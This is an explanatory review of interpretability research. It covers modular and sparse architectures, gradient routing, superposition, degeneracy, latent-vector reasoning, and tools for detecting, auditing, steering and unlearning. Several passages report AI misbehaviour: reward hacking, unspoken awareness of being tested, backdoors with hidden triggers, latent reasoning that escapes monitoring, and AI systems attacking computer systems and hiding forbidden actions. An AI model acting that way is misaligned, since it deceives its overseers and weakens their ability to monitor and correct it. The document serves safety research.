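One way to push a network towards modules is to make some connections more expensive than others. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, call their version brain-inspired modular training, because long connections between brain cells use more energy and space. They give every neuron a position and train the network to minimise

prediction loss + λ · Σ d·|w|

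where w is the value of a weight and d is the distance between the neurons it connects. (They also penalise the neurons' offsets.) A weight of 0.5 across a distance of 4 costs as much as a weight of 2 across a distance of 1. Neurons that work together therefore do best close to each other, and weights that contribute little shrink towards zero.

Gradient descent can change the weights but can't move the neurons, so two neurons that should work together might start far apart and stay that way. The procedure therefore tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer, along with all their connections. It does this every 200 steps in most experiments. A swap doesn't change the network's output, and the procedure keeps the swap if it reduces the penalty on the connections.

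In one test, a network had to calculate x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ from the same four inputs. It separated into two parallel parts, each connected only to the inputs it needed. The error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On a formula for the distance between two points, the error rose about tenfold, but only to 0.0013. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

Visible modules can still be hard to interpret. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 separated into three branches, and Liu and colleagues compared the branches to voters in a majority vote. But removing any one branch reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. If three accurate voters lost one member, the other two would still give the right answer, so each branch probably supplied only part of the information needed. All the experiments were small enough to run on a laptop processor within two hours.

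### Choosing where learning happens

A penalty on distance encourages a network to form modules but doesn't determine what each module learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that does, by limiting which parts of the network each training example can change.

In ordinary training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss L to find how much each activation or weight v contributed to it. Gradient routing adds a factor α to every step:

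D(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over the quantities u that depend directly on v, and D(L) is 1. Training then changes each weight w by −η·D(w), where η is the learning rate. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Suppose v affects the loss through two paths, which contribute 3 and 2 to D(v), for a total of 5. Setting α to 0 on the second path for one example reduces D(v) to 3, so the network doesn't learn from that example through the second path. The network's output on the example stays the same, because α affects only the learning step.

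Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilt them. Training on pictures of 0 to 4 could change only the part of the network that produced the first 16 numbers, and training on pictures of 5 to 9 could change only the part that produced the last 16. A penalty on the size of the 32 numbers encouraged each half to stay near zero when it wasn't needed.

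To check the result, the researchers trained a separate network to rebuild every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blur for every picture of 0 to 4. This separation is hard to get just by choosing the training data. When they trained an ordinary network of this kind on only five digits, its code also contained enough information to rebuild the other five.

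The method can also collect related information that nobody labelled. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues limited what the model learned from predicting the word "California" to one number in the residual stream of the middle layers. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The researchers call this absorption. Once part of a network has learned something useful, that part also helps with related examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

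A larger test shows that the separation can be incomplete. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers directed learning from 20 virology-related words into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model was also using them for ordinary text. The researchers then repaired the model with a little ordinary text and retrained it on two biology examples. Its loss was still 0.18 higher than before on biology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

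### Modular pretraining

Roland and colleagues built gradient routing into the pretraining of language models. Each feedforward layer has a large core, which is always on, and a small extra module for each specialist subject. The subject label of the training text determines which module is on and which weights can change. Virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. During training on general text, a random module is sometimes switched on so that the core learns to work with or without the extra modules.

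The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured its skill in each subject by how much training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Switching off a subject's module had about the same effect as training a new model without texts on that subject.

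When only half of the training texts had labels, switching off modules reduced skill in those subjects to 0.60 on this scale. Filtering out the labelled texts reduced it only to 0.85, because the model still learned from the unlabelled ones. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the difference, but they haven't tested this directly. Even 0.60 is well above zero, partly because a model can learn much of what it needs to predict specialist text from general text.

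The extra modules can also be added later. With complete labels, Roland and colleagues got similar results by training the core alone, then freezing it and adding a small set of weights for each subject. In both methods, the researchers control which data can change which weights, so they know where the knowledge of virology is, but not how that module works.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) shows that a model can also form useful groups of experts without subject labels. The model is a mixture of experts with 14 billion parameters, of which one billion are active on each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that is always on. An ordinary mixture of experts would let every token use any of the others. During EMO's training, the router averages its scores for the experts over a whole document and picks a pool of experts that every token in the document must use. The pool's size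 varies at random between documents.

The researchers also trained an ordinary model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. They then kept only the experts most useful for a subject, such as mathematics or history, and tested both models on exam questions about that subject.

| Share of experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
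| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

Both models had room for separate modules, but only EMO's training rule made groups of experts useful by themselves. The full EMO model scored about the same as the ordinary one on this exam (42.8% against 42.4%), but slightly worse on most other tests, including school mathematics problems (12.0% against 13.9%).

Load balancing over only a few documents scatters a subject over many experts, which conflicts with the pool. Training was unstable with that kind of balancing, so the researchers balanced over many documents instead. Keeping a quarter of the experts still leaves about 32 per layer. The test shows that these are enough for a subject, but it doesn't show that each has a clear role or that the other experts contain nothing about that subject.

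EMO changes what we should conclude from Mittal and colleagues' experiments. Training by prediction error alone still seems a poor way to get specialised modules, but designers don't need to know the subtasks in advance, because in EMO the boundaries between documents provided enough information.

### Specialisation in dense models

Large language models can also separate some functions without built-in modules. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six dense models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks across language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated how much every feedforward neuron contributed to the choice between two answers and selected the top 0.1%.

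The selected neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same area and by 3.0% for tasks in different areas. Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from a version of the problem that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5% on tasks in different areas. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average values gave similar results.

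The neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were mostly in the same middle and late layers, so they specialised without forming separate structural modules. The extreme sparsity that Béna and Goodman needed therefore can't be a general requirement. Béna and Goodman's network learned one small task, whereas a language model learns a wide variety of tasks, and Han and colleagues suggest that the need to prevent interference between different skills encourages separation. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

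These results also limit the conclusion that networks don't reuse functions. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic problems in different formats, such as digits and words, use the same neurons. Csordás and colleagues had found that a network with separate inputs and outputs for two sums learned a separate adder for each. A language model receives every problem and gives every answer as tokens, and attention can move information between positions. This may solve much of the routing problem that made reuse difficult in the smaller network.

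The separation and the reuse are both partial, though. Most of the neurons important for one task weren't among the most important for another task in the same area. The 3.0% overlap between areas is far more than chance, since two random sets of this size would overlap by at most 0.1% on average. The researchers also had to find the neurons separately for each task in each model, whereas gradient routing determines in advance where they will be.

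## When does extra freedom make a solution harder to read?

Many of the networks described so far could have learned a clean solution, but training found a messier one. Extra freedom may be part of the cause. It can add a greater number of tangled solutions than clean ones, let a network do the same job in several places, or let a model pass information between steps of its reasoning in a form that people can't read.

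### Do tangled solutions outnumber clean ones?

Butterworth (2025), in *Superposition Without Compression*, argues that polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network is too small. Even with ample capacity, clean solutions may be only a tiny fraction of the low-loss solutions. Training that doesn't favour clean solutions would then almost always end at a mixed one. Butterworth illustrates this with a toy example and suggests, as a rough hypothesis, that it also holds for larger networks.

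The rotated network in the second section shows how this could happen, because every rotation of its features works equally well. If we call a feature clean when its direction lies within 5° of one hidden unit's axis, then 11% of directions are clean with two hidden units, 1.1% with three, and fewer than one in a billion with ten. Adding units therefore makes a randomly chosen rotation much less readable.

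In a comment on the post, Lucius Bushnaq objected that it seemed to treat superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing, and Butterworth accepted the correction. The distinction matters here because the rotated network has no superposition. This version of the counting argument can explain why units are hard to read, but not why features would interfere when the network has room to keep them separate.

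The argument also depends on the freedom to rotate. The networks of Lecomte and colleagues lack that freedom, because each feature goes to one neuron, with a weight of 1 or −1. Two features can share a neuron only if their weights have opposite signs, so with m neurons a feature has 2m possible places. There are (2m)!/(2m − n)! ways to give n features different places, and 2ⁿ·m!/(m − n)! of them give every feature its own neuron. For ten features, this works out as follows:

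| Neurons | Perfect solutions in which no features share a neuron |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

Here, extra width makes clean solutions more common. Counting solutions therefore gives opposite answers depending on whether anything ties features to individual neurons.

### From counting solutions to training

Even if most solutions are tangled, training may not reach all solutions equally often. In the networks of Lecomte and colleagues, it nearly does. A perfect solution picked at random for 256 features and 256 neurons would have about 64 shared neurons on average, which is also what their formula predicts after training.

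Gradient descent can also find very unusual solutions. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small image classifiers in which every weight is either 1 or −1. Among the weight settings that fit the training images perfectly, they estimated how many reach each level of accuracy on new images. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the most common kind of perfect fit was right on 28.5% of new digits, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally shrank with more data. These results are about accuracy, not legibility, but they show that training doesn't always find the most common kind of solution.

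When weights can take any value, the number of solutions matters less than how much of the space of possible weights each one fills. A solution is flat if its weights can change a lot without raising the loss much. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a solution twice as flat along each of N weights fills 2ᴺ times the volume. With 1,000 weights, that is a factor of about 10³⁰¹, so one flat, clean solution could fill more space than an enormous number of sharp, tangled ones. But many small regions can together be bigger than a large one, so we would need to know both the number of solutions and their sizes to tell which kind fills more space.

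The volume hypothesis holds that training tends to find the solutions that fill the most volume in parameter space. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) say the strongest version, in which only volume and loss determine the odds of reaching a solution, is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that volume determines the odds of training ending in one large region rather than another. In their experiments, networks that had overfitted their training data occupied less volume than those that generalised well. This suggests that volume favours simple functions, though a network can compute a simple function in an untidy way.

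The toy models of Jermyn and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Changing only the learning rate produced very different numbers of monosemantic neurons at the same loss. The number of possible solutions was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) show in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* how differently two networks can compute the same thing. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. A small network draws each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. Because position is the only input, researchers can also draw any neuron's activation for every possible input as a single picture.

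People had bred a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as an ordinary layered network, then trained the same layered design from random weights to draw the same skull. The two networks draw practically identical pictures. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one of its weights can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the final output, and changing any single weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

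A rotation could have made a tidy network look messy, so Kumar and colleagues also examined other directions in the activations and changed the weights along random directions. Again, only the evolved network produced meaningful variations of the skull.

The trained network also had more freedom, because its layered design allows many more connections than the evolved network had. Picbreeder's method starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Gradient descent failed to reproduce the skull using only the evolved network's connections, so it apparently needed the extra freedom to find a solution, and that solution was tangled. The comparison favours evolution somewhat, because the target was a picture that an evolved network already drew well.

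Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. They found that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. Separate mechanisms for adding different things would explain this, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Han and colleagues found that newer models use the same neurons for arithmetic in different formats, which suggests that this kind of duplication isn't inevitable.

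Gradient descent can also find tidier solutions if its objective rewards them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained an autoencoder to compress a network's activations and penalised the network when its activations were hard to compress. In a network drawing a butterfly, the penalty left the picture nearly the same but made the neurons' activations follow the butterfly's symmetry much better. With the penalty, a transformer trained on division modulo 97 typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve at least 99% of unseen problems. The evidence that the butterfly network is easier to read comes mainly from looking at its neurons, and the transformer's faster learning isn't a measure of legibility.

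The networks had the same architectures and numbers of weights with and without the penalty, so the same number of tangled solutions fit the task. The number of tangled solutions probably matters most when the training objective, starting weights and architecture don't favour clean ones. An architecture may need to be quite specific to favour clean solutions, since *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that monosemantic features and circuits built from reusable parts emerge only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

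### One job in several places

Extra neurons can also make a network harder to study by duplicating work. Suppose a neuron has activation a and an output weight of 2. If we add a second neuron with the same incoming weights, it has the same activation, and the pair contributes

w₁a + w₂a

The network behaves exactly as before whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2, but ablation gives a different result for each split:

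| w₁ and w₂ | Both neurons | Without the first | Without the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2a | 0 | 2a |
| 1 and 1 | 2a | a | a |
| 5 and −3 | 2a | −3a | 5a |

Depending on the split, the first neuron looks like the only one that matters, half of the mechanism, or something that the second neuron counteracts. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises the sum of the squared weights, favours the even split, for which the sum is 2, compared with 4 and 34 for the others. It therefore encourages networks to spread a job over identical neurons.

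With more copies, ablation can miss the mechanism. Suppose ten copies of a neuron each contribute 0.2, and the model gives the right answer if the total is above 0.5. Any three copies are enough, so there are 120 equally small circuits. Removing up to seven copies doesn't change the answer, so someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

This kind of redundancy is fairly harmless once we notice it. The ten neurons have the same incoming weights, so we can describe them as one unit, and all 120 circuits have the same explanation. Copies that use different methods or also do other work are harder to deal with. Either kind of duplication could explain part of the rise in neurons needed per token as models grow.

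### Thousands of explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explanations of a neural network are identifiable, meaning that the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one setting of its parameters.

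Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough that they could test every possible circuit by running it without the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

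They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

One neuron can have several interpretations because its activation is a number, while a logic gate's output has only two values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as true, and AND if we raise the threshold to 1.5. In one of the networks that Méloux and colleagues examined, the same neuron counted as "not both" with one threshold and "neither" with another. Some of the 45,543 interpretations therefore disagree only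 because each leaves out part of what the neuron computes. An explanation that kept all three activation values would avoid this conflict.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. The larger networks also have far more possible circuits, since 40 connections allow about a trillion combinations, compared with about a thousand for 10 connections. But a researcher looking for the right explanation still has to choose among all the ones that pass the test.

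When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations instead fell as they added gates, up to about four. This suggests that spare capacity matters more than size. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are also few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

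Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which would help with circuits that work only in isolation. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. But two explanations that match on every tested input might predict different results on a new one, so the most useful tests are inputs for which their predictions differ.

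Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the best solutions recovered the true features only if those features were extremely sparse. Other methods can provably find the right directions, but only under their own assumptions about the network or the data.

### Weights that can change without changing the function

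The two copies of a neuron are an example of degeneracy, which means that some changes to a network's weights have no effect on its loss. If the output weights should add up to 2, we can write the loss as

(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

With the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 is a perfect solution. If each weight instead had its own target of 1, the loss would be (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², and only the point (1, 1) would be perfect. The weights that keep this second loss below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. For the first loss, they form a strip with an area of about 0.014 per unit of length, which is about 45 times the disc's area.

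Scherlis and Belrose explain how the local learning coefficient, λ, measures this difference. The volume V(c) of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum shrinks roughly as

V(c) ∝ c^λ

The disc has λ = 1 and the strip has λ = ½. A lower λ means fewer independent combinations of weights affect the loss.

According to *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a network's weights are an unreliable guide to its computation because of degeneracy, meaning that different weights can implement the same function. For example, doubling an attention head's value matrix and halving its output matrix changes both matrices but not what the head does. The paper also draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of degenerate models, which predicts additional degeneracy in trained networks that generalise well.

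But degeneracy is also a sign that the function is simpler than its list of weights suggests. In the two-neuron example, only the sum of w₁ and w₂ is fixed, so describing the network in terms of that sum removes the ambiguity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) extends this idea to weights that matter only for some inputs. Its method splits a network's weights into components so that each input needs as few of them as possible. For example, removing a component that handles French should not change the output on English text.

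Redundancy is most likely when a network has more capacity than its task requires and the penalty for making copies is small. A strict limit on connections increases that penalty, because each copy uses connections that could have reduced the loss elsewhere. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits when they added width without adding connections.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

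Some freedom makes a model harder to oversee by replacing something people could already read. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. At each step, the last layer produces a vector, which the model uses to choose one token. Later steps can use attention to get information from earlier layers, but they receive the last layer's result only as that token.

A vector can carry much more information than a token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most 15.6 bits. Its vectors have 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. A model wouldn't use all of that capacity for reasoning, but even a small part of it is more than a token can hold.

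*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut to remove this limit. Coconut feeds the last layer's vector directly into the next step as input. Training gradually replaces written steps with vectors, and the model still writes its final answer in words (*Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, 2026).

Hao and colleagues found that one vector could represent several possible next steps. In a search with three promising routes, written reasoning would normally have to try one first, while a vector can represent all three at once. Coconut, their method for reasoning with vectors, did better than written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search, and it offered a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

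However, these models no longer leave a written record of their intermediate steps. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which studies how to detect misaligned reasoning in such models, attributes both their efficiency and the safety concern to this change. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what the vectors mean.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that Coconut's vectors lay far from those that represent words, and that disturbing them had little effect on the model's later reasoning. The paper concludes that the vectors act mostly as placeholders, while the model relies on its ordinary computation and on shortcuts in the training data. If so, the vectors carry little useful reasoning, but people still lose the written steps that the vectors replace.

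*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite in models with up to 8 billion parameters. It reports evidence that the vectors carry meaning and that researchers can use them to steer the model's reasoning. The evidence comes from the structure of the vectors, from individual vectors and from interventions.

Both findings could be correct for the models they describe, since one model may learn to use the vectors and another may not. Distance from word vectors is weak evidence that a vector is meaningless, because a model can store information in directions that don't correspond to any one word. The small effect of disturbing the vectors is stronger evidence, but disturbing only one vector could also have little effect if others held the same information. Disturbing all the vectors together would help separate these explanations. Being able to steer a model also doesn't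 mean that people can read everything in its vectors.

A wider channel can still be constrained. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, which trains a model so that, at certain steps, its internal vectors match those of a model that reasons in words. Another method, Soft Thinking, feeds back a mixture of word vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word. If the mixture is 60% "left" and 40% "right", people can see both options directly, which they couldn't do with a Coconut vector. They would still need to find out how the model uses the mixture, and a mixture of hundreds of words could be hard to interpret.

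## Which design choices help people oversee models, and at what cost?

Besides understanding a model's parts, people who oversee it may want to notice harmful text or plans, find behaviours that training introduced without anyone's knowledge, change what the model does, or remove dangerous knowledge. In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons help with these four tasks. They used open models with ordinary architectures, so their results show what people can do with readable neurons but not whether a different architecture would have worked better.

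Most tools for these tasks, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, must be trained. Shone and Dunlap instead picked existing neurons, using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They based each choice on the passages that activated the neuron most strongly, a machine-written description, and the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that translates the neuron's output into words the model might produce.

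### Detecting harmful text and intentions

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Small differences between detectors matter when harmful text is rare. Suppose 100 of a million messages are harmful, and two detectors each catch 90 of them. If one wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and the other 0.1%, people must check about 10,000 false alarms from the first and 1,000 from the second. A company with plenty of labelled examples would therefore probably use a trained classifier. Neurons could be more useful for a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected examples.

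Harmful intentions are harder to detect than harmful text, because a model can write about hacking without trying to hack anything, or cheat on a task without mentioning it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers trained probes to detect this signal while the model runs. These probes only give a score, though, and people may also want to know what the model was doing and why.

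*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The tool uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation vector into text, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. If the text leaves out something important, the second model can't rebuild the vector.

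Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this tool to look for cases where the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, the tool found signs of this in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The tool also found such signs in 4% of ordinary conversations, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence by itself. But the rate changed as the researchers predicted when they made the tests more realistic or steered the model's awareness of being tested, and this is stronger evidence than the rate alone.

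Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards true explanations. An explanation could include a false detail and still help the second model rebuild the vector, so they checked their findings with other methods.

### Finding hidden behaviours

Readable neurons gave the clearest benefit in an audit of finetuned models. Finetuning trains a finished model further to adapt it, and can add behaviours that rarely appear in the model's answers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, describes the audit in detail. Shone and Dunlap collected 68 small sets of finetuned weights. Of these, 58 gave a model a hidden behaviour, such as treating false facts as true or assuming the user's gender, and the other ten were clean controls.

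The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received no information about the finetuning. It examined each of the 58 altered models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

| Tools available to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

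The neuron readings therefore added 14 percentage points, fewer than the 21 from the steering tool. These percentages cover only models that had something to find, so they don't show how often the auditor would raise a false alarm.

In one case, finetuning had taught a model to bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. This was possible because finetuning seems to reuse neurons whose functions were set in pretraining. A neuron that had always helped produce words about food, for example, would probably keep doing so, and the auditor could notice that finetuning had changed what activated it.

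This method compares the finetuned model with the version before finetuning. It is less clear how auditors would find a behaviour that developed during pretraining, when there is no earlier version to compare the model with. The researchers also knew the right answers, and another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 graded the audits against them. In a real investigation, nobody would know whether the model had a behaviour to find.

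### Steering with neurons

To steer a model, people usually add a fixed vector to its residual stream while it runs:

h′ = h + c·v

Here v is the steering vector and c sets its strength. Researchers often learn v from examples, but every neuron already has an output vector that it adds to the stream when it fires. Shone and Dunlap found that these output vectors steered models about as well as vectors from trained methods.

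A vector that steers a model towards a topic need not represent that topic. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third task. These vectors may be unusual, because Hewitt trained them specifically to have these effects. But they show that we can't infer a vector's effect at one strength from its effect at another, or the effect of a sum from the effects of its parts.

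Steering can also fail to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do this in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction from an earlier probe, which had successfully detected backdoored models, worked no better than steering along random directions. So a neuron that is good for detecting a behaviour may be useless for controlling it, and vice versa. A direction based on the trigger itself did better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests could miss the damage that steering did to a model's written answers.

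### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning methods train a model to stop giving dangerous information while keeping its other abilities. Shone and Dunlap used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity to test 23 models trained this way. Some of the models scored close to 25% when they had to answer A, B, C or D, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

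The neurons help explain how the models could fail the first test and pass the second. In some models, unlearning had created something like a backdoor, so that text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's computation. With two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, questions about cybersecurity shifted the model's activations in the same direction. When the researchers removed that direction, the right answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

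Four other methods suppressed answers near the output. The right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then drop below other answers in the last layers. There, neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times stronger, or hundreds of times stronger with one method. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons returned some of the right answers to first place.

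Blocking an answer can still be useful, but it gives less protection when people can download the weights and change them. Deleting knowledge from an ordinary model by removing neurons is also hard. Shone and Dunlap had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. After they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named another Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges. Many neurons also serve several facts, like the "John" neuron described earlier.

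Architecture may matter more for removing knowledge than for the other three tasks. Deleting experts from MONET almost completely removed its knowledge of some programming languages, and modular pretraining lets developers choose where specialist knowledge goes before the model learns it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists two projects of this kind, from December 2025 and July 2026. If training has kept knowledge of virology mostly in one module, people can remove that module without first tracing hundreds of shared neurons. They should still use a stricter test than multiple-choice questions, such as measuring how quickly the model relearns the subject.

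### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models completely by dividing them into readable components and explaining how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

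Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to find out quickly what led a model to act as it did.

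Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have progressed faster. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitoring its models in use, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe.

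The near-term case for legible architectures is weaker because they require training a new model from scratch, whereas probes and text-writing tools work on existing models. If a weight-sparse model takes hundreds of times more compute to reach the same ability, it can't help anyone investigate an incident involving a leading model this year.

The longer-term case is stronger, partly for the same reasons that led Anthropic to change course. When OpenAI introduced its weight-sparse models, it argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful now but could stop working. A full account of the model's computation would rest on fewer assumptions, though it might take much longer to produce. OpenAI also hopes researchers can collect circuit patterns that recur in sparse models and use them to decide what to look for in leading models.

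Legible models could also help test the new tools that describe activations in text. Researchers have few ways to check these descriptions in an ordinary model, but in the weight-sparse model that closes strings, they know which neuron records the type of quotation mark. They could run a tool on that model and see whether its description gives the right type and changes when they change the neuron. A small model would be enough for this test, so the inefficiency of weight sparsity would matter much less.

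### How the designs compare

The table lists the main designs. The figures come from different tests, so they don't show which designs are most legible. "Largest model" means the largest model tested for legibility, and its size includes all parameters unless otherwise noted.

| Design | Freedom added | Constraint | What became clearer | Largest model | Effect on performance | Use in released models |
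|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider dense layers | More neurons and weights | Only those of ordinary training | Neurons in image models became more specific, but language models needed more neurons per token | 27 billion | Better | Standard, as in Gemma 3 |
| Weight sparsity with extra width | More possible places for connections | Few nonzero weights | Circuits were about 16 times smaller | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for similar ability | Research models only |
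| Gate on attention outputs | A factor for each head, or each number in its output | Between 0 and 1, depending on the current token | Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 7.3% or less | 15 billion | Slightly better | Qwen3-Next, some layers of Kimi K3 |
| Registers in image models | Spare tokens | The model discards them at the end | Attention maps had fewer stray bright spots | About 1 billion | Better on most tests | A version of DINOv2 |
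| SoLU | None | Neurons compete with each other | People could explain more neurons' strongest activations | 50 billion | About the same with normalization | Research models only |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | Many subnetworks | Only a few run per token | Single neurons did better on probes, perhaps because of the router's sorting | About 47 billion | Better for the same compute | gpt-oss, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GLM-4.7-Flash |
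| Expert pools for whole documents (EMO) | Many subnetworks | Tokens in a document share a pool | Groups of experts worked by themselves on a subject | 14 billion | Similar on one exam, slightly worse on most other tests | Research models only |
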